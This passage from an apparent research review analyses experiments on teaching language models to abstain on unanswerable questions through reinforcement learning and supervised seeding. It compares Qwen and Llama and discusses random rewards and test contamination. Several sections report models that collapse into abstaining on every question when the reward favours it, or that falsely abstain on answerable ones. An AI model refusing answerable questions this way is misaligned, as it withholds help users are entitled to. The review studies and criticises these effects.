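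Because 60% of the questions were unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell which ones were answerable would have earned more accuracy reward by always abstaining. The small loss on answerable questions means these models could tell the difference. But they were all reasoning models that already abstained on some questions, so this is evidence about amplifying existing abstention.

### Amplified or created

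In all these experiments, either the starting models already abstained sometimes on the prompts or tasks used, or nobody measured how often they did. Abstentions were often plentiful. If Qwen3-14B had abstained on 21% of its attempts at every training question, about 84% of Terven's groups of eight attempts would have included at least one abstention. Sharpening can explain a large rise in abstention from such a starting point.

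Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, is the best candidate for a case where reinforcement learning created abstention rather than amplifying it. It almost never abstained on mathematics after training on the 10% mix, but it abstained on most unanswerable problems after training on the 30% mix. However, its prompt included the phrase "I don't know", and it still used that phrase on 16% of SelfAware questions after training on solvable problems alone. Some of its samples on mathematics could well have contained the phrase too. The only way to settle this is to sample the untrained model many times with the same prompt.

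Abstention rates can't show whether training improved a model's ability to recognise unanswerable problems. After training, Qwen2.5-7B had an 81% abstention rate on UMWP and a false abstention rate of at most 12% on GSM8K. Under the bell-curve picture, this means its scores for the two kinds of problem were at least two standard deviations apart. But the untrained model might have separated them equally well and had a higher threshold for abstaining, and we can't tell without its false abstention rate.

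Jha and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Granite model, which almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics, did not learn to do so from rewards alone. Training succeeded with models that began with more abstentions. Together, these results favour the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abstention, though the experiments also differ in reward, algorithm and task.

### From mathematics to factual questions

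Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics, yet its abstention rate on SelfAware, a set of factual questions, reached 94%, compared with 1% when the training data contained no unanswerable problems. The instruction-tuned version reached 99%. They take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty.

A general readiness to abstain would produce the same scores. Every SelfAware question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to anything other than a mathematics problem would have scored 100%. The researchers didn't test the models on factual questions with known answers. Even if the models treated such questions differently, they might have been recognising a style of question, as the word-counting classifiers did.

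*TruthRL* offers better evidence of judgement, because its tests include questions that the model can answer. After training on CRAG without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 91% of MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that each require several facts. Its wrong answers fell to 7% of their previous number, and its correct answers to 46%. The loss of correct answers is large, but the abstention is selective. If the model had become more likely to abstain regardless of the question, both would have fallen at the same rate.

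The same paper tested transfer in the other direction, from factual questions to GSM8K. After reinforcement learning on CRAG, the model's abstention rate on these solvable math problems rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, and its accuracy improved slightly.

For comparison, the researchers used SFT to teach the starting model to reply "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed to answer in 256 attempts. This version abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got 2.4% right, whereas the starting model had solved 83%. On a test of only unanswerable mathematics problems, its abstention would probably have appeared to transfer very well.

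## Supervised examples of abstention before reinforcement learning

Seeding gives a model written examples of abstention to imitate before reinforcement learning begins, so that abstentions appear in its samples. If a short round of SFT raises a model's abstention rate on every question from 0.03% to 30%, the share of groups of eight samples that contain both an abstention and an answer rises from 0.24% to 94%. Under the simple growth estimate used earlier, the seeded model needs about 900 times less training to reach a 50% abstention rate.

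*Mem-π* (2026) tested this effect directly, though not in question answering. A memory module for AI agents could emit a special abstention token when it had nothing relevant to offer. When the token started with a probability of about 50%, the abstention rate settled within roughly 100 training steps, at 21–39% depending on the benchmark. When the token started near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never caught up with the version that started near 50%. The reward alone could therefore make a very rare abstention fairly common, but much more slowly. *S-GRPO* (2026) proposes adding supervised signals during reinforcement learning itself for vision-language models that fail on every response in a group.

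Experiments that train a model on supervised examples of abstention before reinforcement learning are harder to interpret than those with reinforcement learning alone, because the examples can contain responses that the starting model would never have produced. If the trained model abstains well, we need to know how it would have done with supervised fine-tuning alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with a good prompt and no training.

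### Choosing the examples

The simplest method is to choose the abstention examples at random. Jha and colleagues replaced the correct answers to 30% of their medical training questions with "I don't know". This data can't teach a model when to abstain, because the replacements don't depend on the questions. At best, the model learns to abstain about 30% of the time on every question. Reinforcement learning then has plenty of groups that contain both answers and abstentions, but it still has to teach the model which questions to abstain on.

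In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues instead used the model's own mistakes to decide which examples should express uncertainty. They asked the model each training question once. Every training example then gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Later work, including that of Jha and colleagues and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), replaced the answer itself with "I don't know".

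A single attempt is a noisy test, since a question that the model gets right half the time is labelled by chance. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried a version that labels questions without using the correct answers. It samples ten replies to each question and marks the half with the most varied replies as unsure. This version was generally slightly better than the original at ranking the model's correct answers above its wrong ones.

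The R-Tuning experiments used true base models, OpenLLaMA-3B and two sizes of LLaMA. They included three sets of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. Before R-Tuning, the models abstained on 2–28% of these questions, although the prompt allowed them to abstain. Afterward, they abstained on 87–99%. Supervised fine-tuning can clearly teach a base model to abstain, but these sets contained no answerable questions, so the rates don't show how often the models would also abstain on questions that have answers.

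Zhang, Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching the number of questions answered. They tested several methods of teaching abstention against a two-step alternative that trained a model only to answer accurately, then withheld answers that a separate probe rated as doubtful. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, R-Tuning's error rate on the questions it answered averaged 8.1 points higher than the alternative's. The error rate of *TruthRL*, which uses no seeding, was within 1.5 points of the alternative's.

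Random replacement and R-Tuning both teach a short phrase. Other researchers have a stronger model write out the reasoning that leads to an abstention, so the examples can also show how to find the missing information. Judge-Then-Solve's warm-up is a partial exception, because Gu and colleagues meant it to teach the layout of a response more than abstention.

### Granite on mathematics

Jha and colleagues tried seeding because Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, rarely abstained on open-ended mathematics. The table shows their results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column is calculated from the others.

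| Training | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 54% | 0.03% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | −0.25 | 66% | 34% | 0.0% | 66% |
| Random seeding, then reinforcement learning | −0.5 | 35% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
| R-Tuning, then reinforcement learning | −0.5 | 21% | 34% | 44% | 39% |
| R-Tuning, then reinforcement learning | −0.25 | 9% | 10% | 81% | 46% |

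Seeding evidently produced a model that abstains. Jha and colleagues say that random seeding halved wrong answers while lowering accuracy by only 10 points, but their baseline is the untrained model. Reinforcement learning alone cut wrong answers to 34% and raised correct ones to 66%. Compared with that run, random seeding lowered wrong answers by 8 points and correct ones by 31. A selective model should become more accurate on the problems it still attempts, but the randomly seeded model was less accurate on its attempts than the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which attempted every problem.

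The seeded model also scored poorly on the reward it was trained with. With abstentions scored at −0.5, it averaged about −0.11 per problem, while the untrained model would have averaged −0.08 and the model trained without seeding +0.32. For the seeded model to match the model trained without seeding, an abstention would have to be worth about +0.59, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

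These figures come from a test set of around 100 problems, according to Jha and colleagues. At that size, the loss of correct answers is far too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the 8-point drop in wrong answers. Zero abstentions in 100 responses are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so there is no evidence that reinforcement learning alone lowered the rate. The starting figure of 0.03% must come from a larger sample, because one abstention in 100 responses would be 1%.

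### Was rare sampling the obstacle?

Jha and colleagues attribute the failure of reinforcement learning alone to insufficient exploration, meaning the model abstained too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it. This is plausible, since an abstention rate of 0.03% would yield only about 19 useful groups in 8,000. But the reward also did little to encourage abstention. Abstaining earned a reward of −0.25, which is better than the expected reward for answering only when the chance of being right is below 37.5%. Granite solved 46% of the problems before training and 66% after.

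The medical questions help to separate the two explanations, because Granite abstained on 6.6% of them from the start. If that rate were similar for every question, about 42% of groups would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning alone still left the rate almost unchanged, at 7.0%, with a reward of −0.25. The rate rose to 78% with a reward of 0 and to 100% with a reward of 0.3. So a reward of −0.25 barely changed the abstention rate even when the model had plenty of abstentions to reinforce, and it is the only value that Jha and colleagues report for reinforcement learning alone on MATH. Running MATH with a reward of 0 or 0.3 would have been a much better test of whether rare sampling was the obstacle.

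Some evidence favours their explanation. The run in the last row of the table used the same reward as the run without seeding but ended with 81% abstention instead of none, so the starting model matters a great deal. But R-Tuning may also have damaged the model's ability to solve problems, in which case abstaining would more often earn the higher reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling either. MATH results for the seeded models before reinforcement learning would show how much of the abstention each stage contributed, but Jha and colleagues don't report them.

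On the medical questions, seeding wasn't needed and didn't help. Each cell below gives the abstention rate, followed by Granite's accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| Reward for abstaining | No seeding | Random seeding | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0%, 49% | 3%, 40% | 4%, 51% |
| −0.25 | 7%, 50% | 21%, 49% | 8%, 51% |
| 0 | 78%, 71% | 73%, 48% | 7%, 51% |

The untrained model was right on 48% of the questions it attempted. With a reward of 0, the unseeded model was right on most of the questions it attempted, while the randomly seeded model abstained nearly as often but was no more accurate than before training. If the test set had 100 questions, each of these two models attempted fewer than 30, so the difference in accuracy is only suggestive. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also instruction-tuned, gave a similar result. After random seeding and reinforcement learning, its abstentions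 rose from 7% to 21% of the questions and its correct answers fell from 65% to 51%, while its wrong answers stayed at about 28%.

Jha and colleagues think R-Tuning did worse than random seeding because about 60% of the model's responses were abstentions after SFT, and reinforcement learning couldn't reverse this. That explanation fits the mathematics results but not the medical ones, where abstention ended at 4–8% and the model gave more correct answers than the randomly seeded one. Changing the reward from −0.5 to 0.1 in the medical experiments barely affected the abstention rate, possibly because R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain consistently on particular questions, which leaves few groups with both abstentions and answers for the model to learn from.

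All of these questions have answers, so this supervised training includes no examples in which the question itself is flawed.

### Abstain-R1

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, come closer to the question of underdetermined problems, and they report most of the comparisons that the Granite study lacks. Their starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned. They trained it in two stages:

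1. **SFT on 4,600 examples.** The questions came from twelve of the datasets in AbstentionBench, about half of them unanswerable. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning and the response. For an unanswerable question, the response had to abstain first and then ask for the missing information or explain the problem.
2. **GRPO for 100 steps.** The problems came from the training part of SUM, the collection of altered mathematics problems described earlier, with about 30% of them unanswerable. The model sampled five responses to each.

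On a solvable problem, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention. On an unanswerable problem, an abstention earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a small language model judged that the explanation matched a reference. Any response could also earn 1 for following the required layout. A model that could not explain its abstentions would therefore gain from abstaining only if it was fairly sure the problem was unanswerable.

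Liang and colleagues tested each version on about 2,900 questions. Justified abstention here means that another model, o4-mini, accepted the explanation.

| Version | Abstention | Justified abstention | False abstention | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
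| SFT alone | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Longer SFT alone | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised abstention almost as much as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with fewer false abstentions. Under the bell-curve assumption, the model's scores for the two kinds of question were about 1.5 standard deviations apart after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 1.3 after both stages and 1.0 after SFT alone. So this model didn't need SFT to learn when to abstain. Liang and colleagues write that abstention and explanation are both much harder to acquire without SFT, but their results support this only for explanation.

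Reinforcement learning amplified abstention but barely affected justified abstention. This fits the sharpening view, because training could sample abstentions much more often than justified ones. On the mathematics part of the test, the starting model abstained on 6.4% of unanswerable problems and justified its abstention on 0.8%. If the training problems were similar, about 28% of groups of five responses would have contained an abstention, but only 4% a justified one. The automatic judge was also strict. In a sample of 174 explanations, it accepted only 59 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups would have contained a justification to reward.

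Supervised fine-tuning made good explanations common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce. About 71% of the fine-tuned model's abstentions were justified before reinforcement learning, and 81% were afterwards. Without the reward for explanations, the final figure was still 78%, so most of the improvement in explaining came from the supervised examples.

### What examples in the prompt can do

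The five-example prompt is the best evidence about latent ability. Liang and colleagues prompted the starting model with four answerable questions and one unanswerable one, each with a response, without changing its parameters. Justified abstention rose from 0.6% to 44.4%, more than SFT alone achieved. A model can't learn to analyse missing information from one example, so it must already have had much of the ability, even though it rarely showed it by default.

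The effect is even clearer in the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same kind of prompt raised justified abstention from 2.3% to 36.7%, while the overall abstention rate barely changed, from 47% to 46%, and the false abstention rate stayed at about 13%. The model apparently learned from the example to state its reason in the form the grader expected. The default prompt already included an instruction to give an explanation or request the missing information, but this was less concrete than an example.

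Output format probably distorts some of the starting scores too. To count as abstaining, a model had to write "I don't know" inside a mathematical box and then give its explanation. On reading-comprehension questions, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model apparently abstained on 2.5% of unanswerable questions and 23.5% of answerable ones. The model may have said in ordinary words that the passage lacked the answer, which would not have counted. It seems unlikely that it got the distinction backwards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 34% of unanswerable questions overall and received no credit for its explanations, which also looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of ability.

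The prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions by about 1.0 standard deviation, no better than SFT alone and clearly worse than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning's advantage over the prompt could be a small case of expansion, in which the model learned from the rewards to recognise problems it had previously missed. But Liang and colleagues tried only one general style of example prompt in the main comparison. The test also included problems of the same kind as the reinforcement learning data, so the trained model might have learned to recognise traces left by the rewriting.

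On factual questions, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found no comparable advantage. When models trained with *TruthRL* abstained, the starting model had got the question wrong about 84% of the time. They also withheld the starting models' answers when repeated samples disagreed in meaning, until these models answered as many questions as the trained ones. About 85% of the withheld answers were wrong. The *TruthRL* models still had a lower error rate on the questions they answered, because training had improved their answers rather than their choice of when to abstain.

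These results suggest a way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning without a teacher. Researchers could prompt the starting model with examples, collect the justified abstentions it writes, and fine-tune it on those responses with the examples removed from the prompt. If reinforcement learning then worked as well as it did after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's examples, the teacher would have added little beyond a format. Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

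### Where Abstain-R1 improved

The averages conceal a large difference between mathematics and everything else.

| Subject | Abstention, before → after | False abstention, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% → 69% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 3% → 76% | 24% → 29% |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% |
| World knowledge | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% |

In mathematics, the fully trained model abstained on most unanswerable problems and almost no solvable ones, and it solved more problems than before. Many of the unanswerable problems were made by removing or altering a necessary condition, so this is strong evidence that the model abstains accurately on underdetermined problems. But on world knowledge, false abstention rose by 17 points and the model gave fewer correct answers. Reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so it could not directly correct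 false abstention in other subjects.

The test also favours the seeded model. Liang and colleagues drew its questions from the same datasets as the SFT examples and generated the reference explanations with the same procedure. A model that has learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's explanations may match references written by DeepSeek-V3 better than a model that explains equally well in another style. They also used part of the test to choose among ten SFT checkpoints. Abstention rose by 59 points on their own test, but the gains were much smaller on two benchmarks not used in training, from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA and from 82% to 91% on SelfAware.

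Before any training, the model that supposedly abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions abstained on 82% of the SelfAware questions that nobody can answer. A single low abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model needs supervised examples of abstention before reinforcement learning.

### Questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, studied TimeQA, a dataset of questions about what was true at a certain time according to a supplied document. For example, a question might ask who Anna Karina's husband was in 1966 when the document names only the man she married in 1968. The correct reply is then "No Answer".

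Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on reasoning written by OpenAI's o1. They kept only examples that o1 had answered correctly, which left 2,119 for the easier version of TimeQA and 1,045 for the harder one. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward correct answers and warranted abstentions. The final model gave more exactly correct replies than GPT-4o on both versions. Zhou and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "fails" without the fine-tuning stage, but they give no figures for that run. The model could have failed at abstaining, at answering or only at following the output format, so the claim adds little to the case for fine-tuning first.

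The figures they do give show that the share of unanswerable questions in the training data strongly affects how often the model abstains. In one run, 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, as in the original dataset, and the model abstained on 38% of unanswerable test questions and 9% of answerable ones. When they raised the share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

The reward helps to explain the collapse. A warranted abstention earned 1, while an answer could earn up to 2, depending on how closely it matched the reference. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that couldn't tell them apart would earn more by always abstaining unless its answers to the answerable ones averaged more than 1. The first run ended at roughly that average, so a model still learning to answer would have earned less. Seeding ensured that the model could sample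 abstentions, but always abstaining could still earn more than trying to answer.

Training meant to teach abstention also nearly eliminated it on other material. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the untrained model abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions and 71% of answerable ones. After seeding and reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it abstained on fewer than 1% of either. The untrained model barely distinguished the two kinds, so training mostly removed a general tendency to abstain, rather than an ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

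### The costs of seeding

Too many abstentions in the seed can make a model stop answering questions it could have answered. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the examples for R-Tuning, and perhaps 10–20% for random seeding, though they tested neither range. Liang and colleagues' longer SFT run, which used carefully written examples and additional reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, had the same problem. It produced more justified abstentions than any other version, but it also had the highest false abstention rate in the table, and its solve rate on answerable questions was 10 points lower than the two-stage model's.

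Penalizing abstention on solvable problems during reinforcement learning can reduce needless abstentions without returning the model to its old habit of answering when it should abstain. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, false abstention fell from 36% with no penalty to 20% with the full penalty. Warranted abstention also fell, from 82% to 68%.

Too few abstentions in the training data can make a model abstain less. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on TimeQA, where few questions are unanswerable, made the model overconfident, so it abstained less on both kinds of question. They didn't consider SFT a reliable way to teach uncertainty, even when the data included some abstentions. Reinforcement learning after the seeding stage did better on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it also made the model guess more.

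Fixed phrasing in the supervised examples is harder to correct later. A standard reply such as "I don't know" is easy to grade automatically, but the model may learn to associate it with a question's style instead of checking what information the question contains. Liang and colleagues describe earlier supervised fine-tuning methods as prone to this, so that rewording a question changes whether the model abstains. If the reward also accepts only the standard phrase, reinforcement learning strengthens its use and doesn't reward a more useful reply, such as "You haven't said how long each sprint is."

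## Qwen and Llama: how the model family affects what is learned

Most of the experiments on training models to abstain started from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models. In mathematics, the same reinforcement learning recipe has often improved Qwen a great deal and Llama very little. If RLVR mainly amplifies what a model already does, the gap could come from something Qwen learned in pretraining and Llama did not. A similar difference in pretraining could affect how quickly each family learns to abstain.

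### Checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen got about 60% correct and Llama about 30%.

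The researchers then used another language model to count four habits in the responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama and Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues seeded Llama with Countdown solutions that contained them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the habits. Longer responses alone were not enough, since Llama stayed at 30–35% when seeded with empty reasoning or with placeholder text of the same length.

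These seeds all came from the game itself, so the researchers also tried continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. They made one version from documents that showed the habits and a control version from documents that mostly lacked them. Llama matched Qwen's progress after training on the first version but improved little after training on the control. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both versions as questions with worked answers, so exposure to Qwen's style can't explain the difference.

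Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful responses. Their results support this for one game and one pair of small models. They mention recognising the limits of one's own knowledge as another behaviour worth studying, but didn't test it.

### Further pretraining for Llama

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same two base models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Qwen improved on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama typically began its responses with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely rose, and on GSM8K they fell.

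The researchers then mid-trained Llama, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, followed by 20 billion that added worked solutions and instruction data. Before reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions averaged 23.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, up from 10.6% for the original Llama. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

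Some of this gain may come from practice on similar problems, because the added solutions included material derived from GSM8K and MATH, which also supplied benchmark problems. The choice of web text also mattered. In separate 20-billion-token runs, training on MegaMath-Web-Pro made reinforcement learning much more effective, while training on FineMath-4plus barely helped.

In a longer run, Llama versions mid-trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. Models with the same starting score can therefore differ in ways that affect later learning. Likewise, two models with the same starting abstention rate might learn to abstain at different speeds.

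### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
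| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: the reward was random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from what the researchers call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code and predicts its output without running it. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. Before training, it was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35% for responses without code, but only 28% fits the overall score.)

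Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code responses under random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, since random rewards alone give every response an average advantage of zero. Suppose the rule stops updates from pushing a token's probability more than 20% up or down in one round. A token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but updates stop pushing it down once it reaches 72%. Random pushes therefore don't cancel out, and responses that were already likely become more common. Without clipping, results varied by chance from run to run. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of the paper but made clipping their main explanation in the February 2026 revision.

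In a model that almost always answers, the same bias would favour answering over abstaining. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov used such a control when they rewarded "underivable" verdicts at random. Without one, researchers could wrongly attribute a change in Qwen's abstention after training to the reward.

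### Have Qwen models seen the answers?

Some of Qwen's gains may also come from contamination, meaning that test problems were in its pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving base models the beginnings of benchmark problems. One problem asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only the words before "it true that", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different question.

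The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse. They conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from memorised problems, not general mathematical strength. Shao and colleagues' AIME results fit this view. Random rewards raised scores by about 10 points on the 2024 exam, but on the 2025 exam, which was published after the models' training cutoff, only rewards for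 correct answers raised scores by more than 4.5 points. But each exam has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

There are several replies to the objection that Qwen had memorised test problems. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalling stored answers can't explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that none of its training datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This reply is weaker, because web text can contain unlisted copies of problems and the objection mainly concerns test problems. Long arithmetic expressions also need different skills from competition problems, so random rewards may have failed on them for reasons other than the lack of memorised answers. Leaked competition problems are also unlikely to explain Qwen's lead at Countdown.

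Low starting scores may also exaggerate Qwen's gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template greatly lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' reported scores with official or standardised ones.

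The dispute continued in 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers clipping, contamination and the model's general strength as explanations. It calls the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

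*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) describes a more controlled experiment on two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. The researchers trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and the results still differed. Differences in sampling can't explain this, so mid-training must also have changed how the model learned from a given response.

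Contamination could make Qwen look worse at abstaining. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it still reached the original answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. If a test deletes information from a well-known problem, a model that remembers the original may fill in the missing number, and the test would count this as failing to notice that it was missing. Newly written problems would avoid this.

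### A prediction for abstention

The reasoning results suggest a hypothesis about abstention. If two base models of the same size get the same prompts, training problems and rewards, the one whose pretraining text more often includes statements that information is insufficient should learn to abstain in fewer training steps.

This assumes that such text makes a model more likely to abstain on the training prompts, and that a higher starting rate speeds up learning. The simple growth estimate used earlier supports the second assumption, but nobody seems to have tested the first.

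The statements would also have to appear where information is missing. Text with "I don't know" after all sorts of questions would make a model more likely to abstain without helping it tell which problems lack information. Gandhi and colleagues' seed examples worked even with wrong answers because they contained the useful steps. The equivalent for abstention would be text that lists the information given in a problem and checks whether it is enough to solve it.

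We can't predict from Qwen's advantage in mathematics which family should learn to abstain faster. A habit of checking could help a model notice that a problem is missing a number, but training on solvable problems could teach it to treat every problem as solvable.

### Llama and Qwen on the same questions

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues reported training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both post-trained models, on the same 656 factual questions. Their method, TIAR, keeps the ternary reward. After normalisation, it adds the difficulty term described earlier (1 − 2c, where c is the share of correct attempts) to each abstention's advantage. Putting this term in the reward instead would raise the group's average reward on hard questions and weaken the push towards rare correct answers.

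In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65. If no response in the group abstains, TIAR has nothing to adjust, so it still depends on how often the model abstains at the start of training.

The researchers tested the trained models on AbstentionBench. The table gives the models' results on one dataset for each reason to abstain. "Warranted" is the share of abstentions that were correct.

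| Reason to abstain (dataset) | Llama: abstention | Llama: warranted | Qwen: abstention | Qwen: warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context (UMWP) | 63.8% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Unclear intention (BBQ) | 92.4% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 98.1% |
| False premise (QAQA) | 46.7% | 77.3% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| Answer may have changed (FreshQA) | 75.1% | 73.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Personal opinion (KUQ) | 69.7% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 83.8% |
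| Nobody knows (Known Unknowns) | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 65.7% |

On UMWP, the dataset closest to underdetermined problems, Qwen abstained far more often than Llama, but more of its abstentions were unwarranted. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable problems, Llama abstained on about 0.6% of the answerable ones and Qwen on about 10%. Under the bell-curve picture, the two kinds of problem were then about 2.9 standard deviations apart for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. With Qwen's threshold, Llama would have abstained on about 94% of the unanswerable problems, so most of the difference in how often the models abstained would come from the threshold.

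Pan and colleagues write that Qwen did better "across the board", but Llama did better on Known Unknowns. The percentages for that benchmark fit a test with 23 answerable and 23 unanswerable questions, in which Qwen abstained on 12 of the answerable ones and Llama on one. Yet Qwen also received credit for answering all 23 answerable questions correctly. The judge must have counted some responses as both abstentions and correct answers, perhaps because Qwen added a caveat. If this also happened on UMWP, Qwen's false abstention rate there was actually lower than 10%. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may have scored the two families' responses differently.

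On UMWP, Llama abstained on 61–66% of the unanswerable problems and Qwen on 93–98% across five training methods. Because the gap persisted whichever method was used, much of it probably existed before training, and Pan and colleagues also suspect that Qwen had the stronger starting ability. The paper gives no scores for the untrained models, so this experiment can't show which family learned faster.

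Each result comes from a single run, and results could vary a lot between runs. When the researchers multiplied the adjustment by 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, Llama's accuracy on FreshQA was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55% respectively. They conclude that a small adjustment destabilises training, but one unlucky run could also explain the drop to 37%.

The *TruthRL* experiments described earlier report how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained before training. Without retrieved documents, training with the ternary reward multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 4.5 for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen, which had started with the higher rate. With documents, Qwen again started higher, but its odds grew slightly less than Llama's, by a factor of 3.3 compared with 3.8. These results on factual questions do not clearly support the prediction that the model with the higher starting rate learns faster.

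### Differences within a family

Two Qwen models can differ more than a Qwen model and a Llama model do. Shao and colleagues showed this by forcing models to begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | MATH-500, ordinary prompt | MATH-500, forced to use Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
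| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |

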